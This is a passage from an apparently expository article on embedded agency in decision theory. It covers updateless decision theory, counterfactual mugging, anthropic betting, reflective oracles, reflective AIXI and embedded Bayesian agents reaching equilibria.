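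### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves a general version of the agreement between the plan and the causal calculation, so the agreement doesn't depend on the driver's particular payoffs. A memoryless Cartesian environment is a world that moves from state to state, with known probabilities that depend on the agent's acts, until it reaches a final state with some utility. In each state the agent receives an observation, and its choice can depend only on that observation.

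For a policy $\pi$, let $F_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$. Let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected utility of doing $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ at every later step. A CDT agent with SIA beliefs that observes $o$ picks an act that maximizes

$$\sum_{s \text{ that look like } o} F_\pi(s)\, Q_\pi(s,a)$$

Taylor's theorem is that if $\pi$ is the best policy as seen from the start, every act $\pi$ takes passes this test. To prove this, suppose the agent does $b$ slightly more often and $a$ slightly less often on observing $o$. The policy's value then changes in proportion to the difference between the two sums, because each visit to a state that looks like $o$ is one opportunity for the change to matter. If $b$ had the higher sum, the change would improve the policy, so $\pi$ could not have been the best.

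The converse fails, because the test changes only one choice and keeps the rest of the policy fixed. If the payoffs are instead 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the motel, the best policy is always to continue, which yields 2. But a driver whose policy is always to exit is certain that he is at the first intersection, and he expects that if he continued, he would exit at the next one and get 0. He therefore exits and gets 1. Taylor compares such policies to the bad equilibria of a cooperative game, in which no player can improve the outcome alone.

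The theorem also covers Newcomb's problem if the predictor predicts by running an exact copy of the agent. An agent that can't tell whether it is the copy gives each possibility probability 1/2. If it is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to fill box B. So a CDT agent that cares about the original's winnings takes one box. However, as Taylor notes, the result requires somebody to have first marked the simulation as a copy of the agent, and it is not clear how to extend it to worlds where nobody has.

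### How EDT counts the evidence twice

CDT works with SIA beliefs because the agent counts only the effects of its current choice. An EDT agent also counts the effects of the other choices that its current choice is evidence about. If it uses SIA beliefs too, it counts those other occasions twice, once in its probabilities and again in its payoffs.

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, the experiment in which the sleeper wakes once after heads and twice after tails, with no memory of an earlier waking. Suppose that at each waking someone offers her a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses $L$ dollars if it landed heads. Before the experiment, the policy of accepting is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × $L$, so she should accept if $L$ is below 2. With SIA beliefs, she gives tails probability 2/3 when she wakes, and the two rules give

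$$\text{CDT: } \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot L > 0 \iff L < 2$$

$$\text{EDT: } \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2 - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot L > 0 \iff L < 4$$

The EDT agent accepts odds of up to 4 to 1 because accepting now is evidence that she accepts at the other waking too.

Rachael Briggs turned this into a sure loss, which Anthony DiGiovanni (2024) retells in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. In a version with whole dollars, Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each waking she can take another, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 to her. If she is an EDT agent with SIA beliefs, she values taking each later bet at about $1.67 (⅔ × 12 − ⅓ × 19). If she takes them all, she loses $2 on heads (17 − 19) and $2 on tails (−14 + 12). A CDT agent with the same beliefs refuses the later bets.

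The same problem can arise without amnesia. Paul Christiano imagines a calculator that is right 99% of the time, in a universe so large that it contains many copies of the agent, all with the same question and similar calculators. The agent cares about the total that the copies win. When its calculator outputs that a mathematical statement is true, the agent becomes 99% confident of the statement. It then reasons that if the statement is true, 99% of the copies saw the same answer and will bet as it does, but if the statement is false, only 1% did. It therefore accepts odds of 9,801 to 1, when 99 to 1 would be fair.

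EDT agents can avoid this by changing how they form beliefs. If Beauty rules out only worlds where she would never have had her present observation, she keeps probability 1/2 for tails, and EDT then gives the correct limit of 2. A reply to Taylor's post proves that, with this weighting, EDT too endorses every optimal policy in a memoryless Cartesian environment. The proof assumes that an act is evidence only about occasions with exactly the same observation. Vincent Conitzer constructed a case in which EDT agents face a sure loss if their acts are also evidence about occasions that look different but are otherwise symmetrical.

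DiGiovanni objects to the repair itself. How likely the coin is to have landed tails is a question about the world, so it seems odd for the answer to depend on Beauty's decision rule or on whether she cares about her other wakings.

### Counterfactual mugging

A driver who calculates carefully on the road has no reason to depart from his best plan. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* presents a problem in which the conflict between act and policy is harder to remove.

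A reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns these rules only after the toss. The coin has landed tails. Should the agent pay?

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 100 = 4{,}950$$

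and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. The agent's memory may be perfect, and its belief that the coin landed tails is correct. The conflict arises because its reward after heads depends on what it would have done after tails. AIXI can't represent such a world, because each of its programs receives the acts the agent performs and never its policy.

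According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, both CDT and EDT recommend refusing to pay once the agent knows how the coin landed, but would recommend committing to pay if the agent heard about the game early enough. If the predictor scans the agent to simulate it, a CDT agent commits only before the scan, when its commitment can still affect the simulation. An EDT agent commits at any time before it learns how the coin landed, since its choice is still evidence about what the simulation does.

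If the agent thinks it might itself be the simulation, it can have a causal reason to pay, as in Newcomb's problem. This reason disappears if the predictor studies the agent's code without running it.

Ordinary threats have a similar structure. In LessWrong's example, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, hunting him down only adds to her loss. But if Bob can tell what sort of person she is, and rarely steals from people who carry out their threats, then a policy of carrying them out may benefit her overall, even though she occasionally loses by following it.

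### Choosing a whole policy

Wei Dai proposed a general solution, updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's agent is an algorithm that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The agent has a prior over programs that might describe the world, some of which call the algorithm as a subroutine. For each possible output, it estimates how these programs would run if the algorithm returned that output on that input, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. It never lowers a program's probability because of what it has observed.

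An agent like this can still learn from experience. Dai describes an algorithm that predicts the color of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and gets a score for accuracy. After one red ball, it maximizes its average score by giving red a probability of 4/9, as Bayes' rule requires. It doesn't need to rule out the runs that began with a white ball, because in those runs it receives a different input, and its output on the present one has no effect. In counterfactual mugging, the output on "tails" does affect what happens when the coin lands heads, so the agent pays.

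Dai soon found that choosing one output at a time was not enough. In an example on LessWrong, an agent sees a coin toss and then asks for either $10 or $20. It gets the money only if it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If the agent thinks it 80% likely that it would have asked for $10 in the other case, then asking for $10 is worth $8 and asking for $20 is worth $4. The agent may therefore settle for $10 whichever way the coin lands.

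Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, is to choose the whole policy at once. In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, $M$ is the probability that the agent's "mathematical intuition" gives to a history $E$ of the world's programs, and $U$ is utility. The original version chooses an output $Y$ for the input $X$, and the corrected one chooses a function $f$ from inputs to outputs:

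$$\text{UDT 1: } \max_Y \sum_E M(X, Y, E)\,U(E) \qquad\quad \text{UDT 1.1: } \max_f \sum_E M(f, E)\,U(E)$$

The corrected agent then returns $f(X)$. In the example, it compares "always ask for $10" with "always ask for $20", and asks for $20.

The numbered volunteer's dilemma, which loops published in November 2026, shows how much this can matter. If at least one of its thousand identical agents pays $1 to volunteer, every agent who didn't volunteer gets $1,000,000. Without serial numbers, either all of them would volunteer or none would, so nobody could win anything. If they could randomize, their best option would be to volunteer with a probability of about 0.7%, which is worth about $992,000 to each agent. With serial numbers, they can follow a policy such as "volunteer if and only if your number is 437", which is worth about $999,000 to an agent that doesn't yet know its number.

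An agent that chooses a single output can't reliably reach this result. From the standpoint of someone who doesn't yet know their number, volunteering is worthwhile only if nobody else will. The agents all reason the same way, so they may all volunteer or all refuse. Agents that choose whole policies avoid this, provided they all break ties the same way.

Number 437 then pays $1 and gets nothing. If it had known its number and how the tie would be broken, it would not have agreed to become this kind of agent. Its position is like that of someone who has already seen the coin land tails.

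### When the coin is a mathematical fact

The predictor can also replace the coin with a digit of pi. If the 10,000th digit is even, she asks for $100. If it is odd, she pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid if it had been even. Someone who doesn't know that the digit is 8 gives each case probability 1/2, so paying has the higher expected value, as before. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concludes that a programmer who doesn't know the digit would probably want to write an algorithm that still pays when given a proof that the digit is even.

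With the digit, it is less clear what the predictor is predicting. A fair coin could have landed either way, but if the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if it were even. This is a logical counterfactual, and *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* identifies it as the difficulty in attempts to formalize the problem. One reader of the first post argues that the problem is well defined if the agent takes the predictor's word for the digit, but not if the agent checks for itself, since a correct check could never give the other answer.

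The agent also has to decide how much mathematics to "forget". Paying is the better policy if the agent's starting probability for an odd digit is above 1/101. An agent that starts out knowing everything it can prove assigns probability zero to an odd digit, and refuses. But an agent that starts out knowing no arithmetic would also pay a stranger who promised that she would have given it $10,000 if 7 × 8 had been 54. Such an agent could hardly work out which policy was best, since that takes arithmetic too. The right starting point is presumably somewhere in between, but nobody has found a principled way to choose it. Forgetting the effects of its own choice was enough for the agent in Parfit's hitchhiker, but it doesn't help here, because nothing the agent does affects the digits of pi.

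A milder version of this difficulty arises with an ordinary coin, because the best policy depends on the prior. Suppose a second predictor gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse the first one. Before meeting either, an agent should plan to refuse the first if the chance of meeting the second is above about 33%. An updateless agent keeps to the plan its prior favored, even after it meets the first predictor.

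DiGiovanni thinks an agent that made no commitment has no reason to pay. Once the coin has landed tails, the world in which it landed heads "simply doesn't exist", and the agent should do what is best given what it knows. It can still commit in advance whenever it gets the chance, because a commitment is an act like any other. On this view, Beauty would avoid Briggs's sure loss by committing on Sunday to refuse the later bets.

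A defender of UDT can point to a symmetrical version of the game, in which the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays makes $9,900 every time, and an agent that always refuses makes nothing. This is a strong reason to build agents that always pay, but it doesn't refute DiGiovanni, who can say that an agent without a commitment still can't change what it would have done on the other result. Both sides accept that the best act and the best policy can differ, and they disagree only about which a rational agent should follow.

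Assumption 4 survives with a repair. An embedded agent can choose its whole policy in advance, judging by its prior. If its only limitation is a poor memory, Taylor's theorem guarantees that a causal calculation made at the time of acting will not give it a reason to abandon the best plan. But an agent that chooses this way must sometimes accept a sure loss for the sake of a possibility it knows is not real, and when it is uncertain about mathematics, it has no settled prior to start from.

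## Learning a world that contains equals: two agents that predict each other

The fifth Cartesian assumption is that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI meets this condition in any world that a program can generate. But an embedded agent may share its world with equally capable agents that try to predict it while it tries to predict them. Its hypotheses must then include agents like itself. A faster computer doesn't help, because the other agents may have one too. Game theorists posed the problem in 1993, and for about twenty years they could solve it only for very small sets of strategies.

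### What a grain of truth guarantees

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if a Bayesian agent's mixture $\xi$ contains a grain of truth (positive weight on the true world $\mu$), the agent's predictions converge to the correct ones. Fix the agent's policy and let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$. With probability 1,

$$\sup_{E}\ \big|\,\xi(E \mid h_t) - \mu(E \mid h_t)\,\big| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

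where $E$ ranges over all events in the agent's future, however distant.

A simpler result shows why the weight matters. If the true world has weight $w$, the mixture gives every history at least $w$ times the probability that the true world gives it. A predictor's surprise at a history is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave that history. Over its whole life, the agent's total surprise is therefore at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits more than that of a predictor who knows the true world. With a weight of 1/1024, the excess is at most 10 bits, so the agent can't keep making serious mistakes forever.

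An agent without a grain of truth has no such protection. The agent from the first section, for example, thinks that a lever either always pays or pays at random half the time. If the lever instead pays on every second pull, the agent rules out the first hypothesis after the first pull that doesn't pay. From then on, it gives each pull a probability of 1/2 of paying, although the pattern is regular.

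Both results hold even when the world contains other agents that learn and change their behavior, provided some hypothesis describes how they learn. Meulemans and colleagues see this as a major advantage over standard reinforcement learning, which assumes that the environment's rules stay the same. But the guarantee covers only what the agent observes while following its own policy, so the agent can remain wrong forever about acts it never tries.

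### How two players lose it

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied the theorem to infinitely repeated games in 1993. Suppose each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Then the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only its own.

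*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which the condition holds. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever. Each assumes the other will cooperate until some particular step, or until its opponent defects, and will defect from then on. A player that expects a defection soon does best to defect just before it, and otherwise does best to cooperate. Either way, its best strategy is of the same kind, so the other player already considered it possible.

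Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this arrangement. If both players are defecting, a player that suspects the other is playing tit-for-tat may have reason to cooperate once to try to restart cooperation. Neither tit-for-tat nor any of the original strategies would do that.

Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding missing strategies to the players' hypotheses may never end. Suppose player 1's best strategy is missing from player 2's hypotheses, and player 2 adds it. Player 2 now predicts player 1 differently, so its own best strategy may change to one that player 1 has not considered. If player 1 adds that strategy, its predictions change, and so may its best strategy. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best strategies of players who use that set as their hypotheses.

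The set of all strategies would qualify, but it is uncountable, and no prior can give positive probability to every member of an uncountable set.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows that the difficulty remains even if the players know everything about each other. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes.

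No other method of prediction could work either. If the first program were going to show heads, the second would predict this and show tails, and the first would predict that and show tails as well. A halting oracle doesn't help, because a program with one can predict ordinary programs but can't in general predict other programs with the same oracle.

### Joint AIXI

AIXI is in the same position as these players. Its hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI's mixture of all these environments can also be approximated this way, but its choices can't. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI isn't even limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to it, although nobody may be able to tell how close the latest guess is. A version of AIXI that chooses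 acts within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best is limit computable, but it too lies outside AIXI's hypothesis class. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

Wyeth and Hutter give the name joint AIXI to their variant with one universal prior over acts and percepts together. For this agent, an act changes the weight of a hypothesis $\lambda$ just as a percept does:

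$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\xi(a \mid h)}$$

Joint AIXI then plans with the resulting percept probabilities $\xi(e \mid h, a)$. It treats its own action as evidence about the world, so it follows a form of EDT.

Wyeth and Hutter test the joint predictor in a very simple environment. The agent has two acts, 0 and 1, and the percept is a reward equal to the act. AIXI soon learns this, because a very short program describes it. But there is an infinite sequence of acts on which the joint predictor never learns it. The probability it gives to the correct reward keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1. The probability it gives to the whole series of correct rewards therefore shrinks to zero as the series grows, whereas AIXI's mixture always gives that series at least the weight of the program that copies the act into the reward.

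The joint predictor does worse because its hypotheses have to account for the acts as well as the rewards. If a program could generate the acts, a slightly longer program could generate both, and the predictor would have a grain of truth. So no program can generate the sequence of acts that causes the trouble.

A small change to the predictor restores learning in many cases. Some programs stop printing after a while, so the probabilities for the next symbol may add up to less than 1. Solomonoff normalization rescales them:

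$$\hat{\xi}(1 \mid h) = \frac{\xi(1 \mid h)}{\xi(0 \mid h) + \xi(1 \mid h)}$$

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized predictor learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the agent does. The probability it gives to the correct percept converges to 1. So the original predictor's error was to give probability to the sequence ending, not to expect the wrong reward, which rescaling would not have corrected. For example, it might have given 0.6 to the right reward, almost nothing to the wrong one, and about 0.4 to the possibility that the sequence was about to end. Whether the result extends to random environments is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

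The original failure is also less damaging than it looks, because the proof lets an adversary choose the acts. Wyeth and Hutter assume this because joint AIXI chooses its acts by a procedure outside its own hypothesis class, and it is hard to prove anything useful about those acts. But joint AIXI may never produce the adversary's sequence. In the copying environment, for example, an agent that always chose the act with the higher reward would produce an endless series of 1s, which the predictor would learn easily. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments when it follows its own policy.

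Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that might do better, which uses the same joint hypotheses but lets only percepts change their weights. The probability it assigns is always at least a fixed fraction of what AIXI's mixture assigns, so it can learn any environment that AIXI can. But the agent's choices still lie outside its hypothesis class, so this mixture doesn't solve the problem of equals.

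### An oracle for programs that consult it

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano solved that problem with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may consult it themselves. Let $M$ be a program that returns 0 or 1 and may toss coins, and let $p$ be a fraction between 0 and 1. The oracle $O$ is reflective if, for every such $M$ and $p$,

$$P(M = 1) > p \ \Rightarrow\ O(M, p) = 1 \qquad\qquad P(M = 1) < p \ \Rightarrow\ O(M, p) = 0$$

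If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

The obvious threat to such a device is a program that looks up its own predicted output and returns the opposite. Let $M$ query the oracle on whether $M$ will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then return 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$. Then $M$ returns 1 with probability $1 - q$.

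- If $q$ is below 1/2, $M$ returns 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, so $q$ would have to be 1.
- If $q$ is above 1/2, $M$ returns 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, so $q$ would have to be 0.
- If $q$ is exactly 1/2, $M$ returns 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. The oracle tosses a fair coin, and its answers about $M$ are correct.

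Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the condition for all programs at once, using a fixed-point theorem of the kind used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. They also extend the condition to programs that may run forever. The oracle then consistently divides the probability that a program never halts between the outputs 0 and 1, so that their probabilities sum to 1.

A program can use the oracle to predict another program without running it. It first asks whether the other program returns 1 with a probability above 1/2. Depending on the answer, it then asks about 1/4 or 3/4, and keeps halving the interval until the estimate is precise enough. This avoids the endless loop that would occur if two programs tried to predict each other by running each other.

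An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two acts. Suppose acts 1 and 0 have expected utilities $u_1$ and $u_0$, both between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability $(u_1 - u_0 + 1)/2$, and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. If the utilities are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent does act 1. If the utilities are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random.

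In matching pennies, both players choose this way. If the second player showed heads more than half the time, the first would always show heads. The second would then always show tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out every combination except both players showing heads exactly half the time. Both acts are then equally good for each player, and the oracle, rather than the player, breaks the tie at random.

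Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When agents of this kind play a one-off game, their choices always form a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. Game theory normally starts from a list of the players, but here the other players are an ordinary part of the program that describes the world. However, the agents follow CDT, and somebody still has to supply a program that computes what each act would cause.

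### Reflective AIXI

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) gives AIXI the same oracle. AIXI's hypotheses are then all programs that may consult the oracle, including worlds that contain other agents of the same type. The agent's predictor converges to perfect predictions in every such world, even one that always outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. In that world, the predictor learns to give each bit its correct probability of 1/2.

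Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein developed this into a solution to the grain of truth problem. They showed that programs with the oracle can compute the mixture of all the hypotheses and follow the best policy for any world in the class. The class therefore contains the Bayesian agents that use it, so no player has to add a missing strategy.

They also proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm lists all possible questions. At stage $k$ it looks for answers to the first $k$ of them, expressed as probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and checks that their behavior so far is consistent with the answers. If it can't extend its current answers to the next stage, it goes back and tries others. Each stage has only finitely many possibilities, so the answers to early questions eventually settle.

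Reflective AIXI considers worlds that AIXI can't represent, yet it is in one respect easier to compute. A program can approximate its behavior ever more closely, which is impossible for AIXI because AIXI must find an act that is exactly the best. Reflective AIXI leaves close comparisons to the oracle, which may give either answer when two acts are equally good. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness.

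### What the players learn

A grain of truth guarantees good predictions, but whether the players also learn to play well depends on what they know about the game.

If the two agents know the payoffs and see every move, Kalai and Lehrer's result applies. In a repeated game, Bayesian players whose hypotheses are all the strategies computable with the oracle eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper only suggested the proof, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) supplied it in full. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the next round end up choosing heads about half the time.

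Earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar had proved that, in games like matching pennies, no set of strategies can meet all four of the following conditions. First, the players must learn to predict each other. Second, simple changes to a strategy in the set, such as swapping the names of the acts, must give another strategy in the set. Third, each player must always have a nearly best reply in the set. Fourth, for every random strategy in the set, the set must also contain a deterministic one that only chooses acts to which the random one gives at least some fixed probability.

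The strategies computable with a reflective oracle violate the last condition. Wyeth and colleagues prove this with a strategy that, at step $t$, uses the oracle to do the opposite of what the $t$-th program in a list of all programs would do. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, so each at some point does something this strategy would never do.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young had a different objection. If nature adds a small random number to each payoff, two acts almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players never randomize. In matching pennies, they then can't both predict each other and play their best replies. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class doesn't include arbitrary real-valued payoffs. The oracle can also adjust how it completes programs that never halt, which can make the values of two acts exactly equal. This answer is valid, but it shows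 that the result depends on exact ties and on payoffs that fit the class.

If the players don't know what game they are in, Bayesian agents can keep playing badly even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. But each has a prior that makes it nearly certain that any departure from its routine would lead to zero reward forever. Their current rewards are high enough that neither agent ever risks testing this belief.

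Thompson sampling is one solution. An agent that uses it picks one hypothesis at random, according to the current weights, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for some time before picking again. It therefore explores more than a Bayesian agent would. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, the probability that each of them is playing within $\varepsilon$ of its best reply converges to 1, for every positive $\varepsilon$ and in every computable game. The agents don't have to know the game, or even that other agents exist.

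The result doesn't guarantee that the two agents cooperate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that defecting forever is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and on chance.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent whose hypotheses include its equals can also learn to predict itself. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an agent called Self-AIXI in 2023. It has a mixture $\xi$ of environments, as AIXI does, and a second mixture $\zeta$ of policies that it might be following. Instead of planning its whole future, it chooses

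$$\pi_S(h) \in \underset{a}{\arg\max}\ Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h, a)$$

where $Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h, a)$ is the expected total reward if the agent does $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Every choice improves a little on the predicted policy, and the agent learns to expect these improvements too.

Catt and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI. One assumption was that the agent's actual policy is in the class of policies it considers, but they didn't construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using a reflective oracle. A further technical condition concerns how the agent behaves after histories that its policy would not produce, and no one has proved that this condition holds for any known class.

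Self-AIXI predicts itself but doesn't treat itself as part of its world. It uses percepts to update only its beliefs about the environment, and its own acts to update only its beliefs about its policy. If a copy of it is playing in another room, its own choice therefore gives it no information about the copy's choice.

Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their embedded Bayesian agents have beliefs about universes, which include the agent itself. Like joint AIXI, the agent updates the weights of the universes after each act and each percept, and it follows a form of EDT. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward given its beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prefer EDT partly because it allows new forms of cooperation, and partly because current AI models also predict by conditioning on what has happened so far.

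Suppose an agent is about to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent thinks two universes are equally likely. In the first, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the second, with probability 0.1. Within each universe, the two players' choices are independent.

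An agent that ignores its own act as evidence expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.5. Cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting 2, so it defects. For an embedded Bayesian agent, cooperating raises the weight of the first universe to 0.9, and the other player then cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, the probability is only 0.18. The two acts are therefore worth

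$$\text{cooperate: } 0.82 \times 2 = 1.64$$

$$\text{defect: } 0.18 \times 3 + 0.82 \times 1 = 1.36$$

and the agent cooperates. Its act has no influence on the other player, but it is evidence of what kind of universe the agent is in.

This calculation works only if the agent's beliefs give every possible history a positive probability, a condition that Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. Otherwise the agent may have to divide by zero, as in the five-and-ten problem. A wide hypothesis class satisfies the condition easily, because including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough.

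A grain of truth is harder to achieve. Neither universe in the example is true, because in both the agent cooperates with a fixed probability, while the real agent compares 1.64 with 1.36 and cooperates for certain. Adding a universe in which it cooperates for certain would change its calculation, and perhaps its choice. An embedded agent's prior helps determine what the agent does, so changing the prior can change which universe is true, whereas a Cartesian agent's prior has no effect on which environment is true.

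Meulemans and colleagues offer two constructions that solve this. One extends reflective oracles to universes. The other, which is new, is the reflective universal inductor, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that consult the predictor itself. A universe can then contain agents that base their decisions on the same predictor, including the agent whose beliefs are in question. They prove that such a predictor exists and that agents using it have a grain of truth. The convergence theorem then applies to the whole universe, so the agent comes to predict both its percepts and its own acts accurately.

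They also show that an agent of this kind doesn't have to be told that others may resemble it. A universal prior gives shorter programs more weight, and a program can describe two copies of an agent in little more space than one. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two copies takes slightly more than 1,000, whereas describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. Under such a prior, the agent's policy is therefore always informative about its environment. If the prior instead treats policy and environment as independent, an embedded Bayesian agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one and would defect against its copy.

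### Equilibria between similar agents

Because these agents treat their own acts as evidence, Meulemans and colleagues replace the Nash equilibrium with two other descriptions of the behavior they settle into. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs about the universe, including how similar the other agents are to it. These beliefs must also agree with everything that happens while the agents follow their policies. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents' behavior is optimal given how similar they really are. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, both can include cooperation between twins in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

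The proofs cover two settings, and all of them assume a grain of truth. The table shows what the agents' behavior approaches in each.

| Setting | Ordinary Bayesian agents | Embedded Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game, with known payoffs and visible moves | Nash equilibrium | Subjective embedded equilibrium, and under additional conditions an embedded equilibrium |
| General environment, with partial information and unknown rewards | Subjective correlated equilibrium | Subjective correlated embedded equilibrium |

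The equilibria in the second row are correlated because the agents have seen different things, which may be related. They are merely subjective because an agent that doesn't know the rewards can be wrong about an act it never tries, like the two agents stuck in their routines at matching pennies.

Meulemans and colleagues get similar results for an agent that plans only $k$ steps ahead, rather than over an infinite future. Like Self-AIXI, it relies on its predictions of itself for the later steps. As it learns to predict its own $k$-step planning, planning another $k$ steps on top of those predictions amounts to planning $2k$ steps, and so on. Under additional assumptions, its behavior approaches approximate versions of the same equilibria.

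An agent in a subjective equilibrium may cooperate because of a false belief. Suppose an agent has cooperated with another for a thousand rounds, believing that if it defected, the other would defect in the same round. It never defects, so nothing contradicts the belief. If the two agents are exact copies, the belief is reasonable. If the other is a program that always cooperates, the belief is false, and the agent could have earned more by defecting. The theorem about subjective equilibria covers both cases, so it shows that embedded Bayesian agents can cooperate stably, but not that they cooperate only with agents that really resemble them.

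### Which oracle?

All these agents need unlimited computing power. Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge in their work on reflective AIXI that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real systems will have to predict each other while uncertain about mathematical facts. Limit computability helps little in practice, because nobody can tell when the approximation has become accurate. Wyeth and Hutter consider the need for unlimited computing power the main limitation of reflective AIXI, and they don't know how such an agent would handle the possibility of improving itself.

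There is also more than one reflective oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle makes both drivers keep left, a second makes both keep right, and a third makes each choose at random, so they collide half the time. All three satisfy the definition, and nothing in the theory favors either of the first two over the third.

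The drivers must also have the same oracle. If one relies on the first oracle and the other on the second, they collide even though each correctly computes its best act under its own oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players share an oracle, though they suggest this may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for one agent that uses the same oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings.

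The choice of oracle can also greatly change an agent's hypothesis class. Wyeth and colleagues note that for any probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle lets a program compute it. An oracle can therefore contain arbitrary information about the world. Every agent's hypothesis class includes the distributions that a program can compute without an oracle, but it isn't known whether all the classes share any others.

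Assumption 5 survives with a repair. With a reflective oracle or a reflective universal inductor, an agent can have a grain of truth in worlds that contain itself and its equals, and its predictions converge to the truth. However, the agent needs unlimited computing power, its equals must share its oracle, and the theory has no rule for choosing the oracle.

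## Beliefs without enough computation: a half-computable sequence

The sixth Cartesian assumption is that thinking uses no resources and is always complete. An agent with a reflective oracle always finishes thinking before it has to act, but real agents often have to act first. A sequence in which half the bits are easy to predict and half are hard shows what goes wrong when the assumption fails.

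The odd-numbered bits are binary digits of π. The first is the digit at position 2, the second is at position 4, the third is at position 8, and the position keeps doubling. Each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it. The hundredth odd bit is digit number $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, so the agent has to predict it long before it could compute it. The rule for the even bits fits in one line of code. (Joint AIXI's predictor failed on a sequence with the same structure, in which rewards copied acts.)

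### Certainty about every theorem

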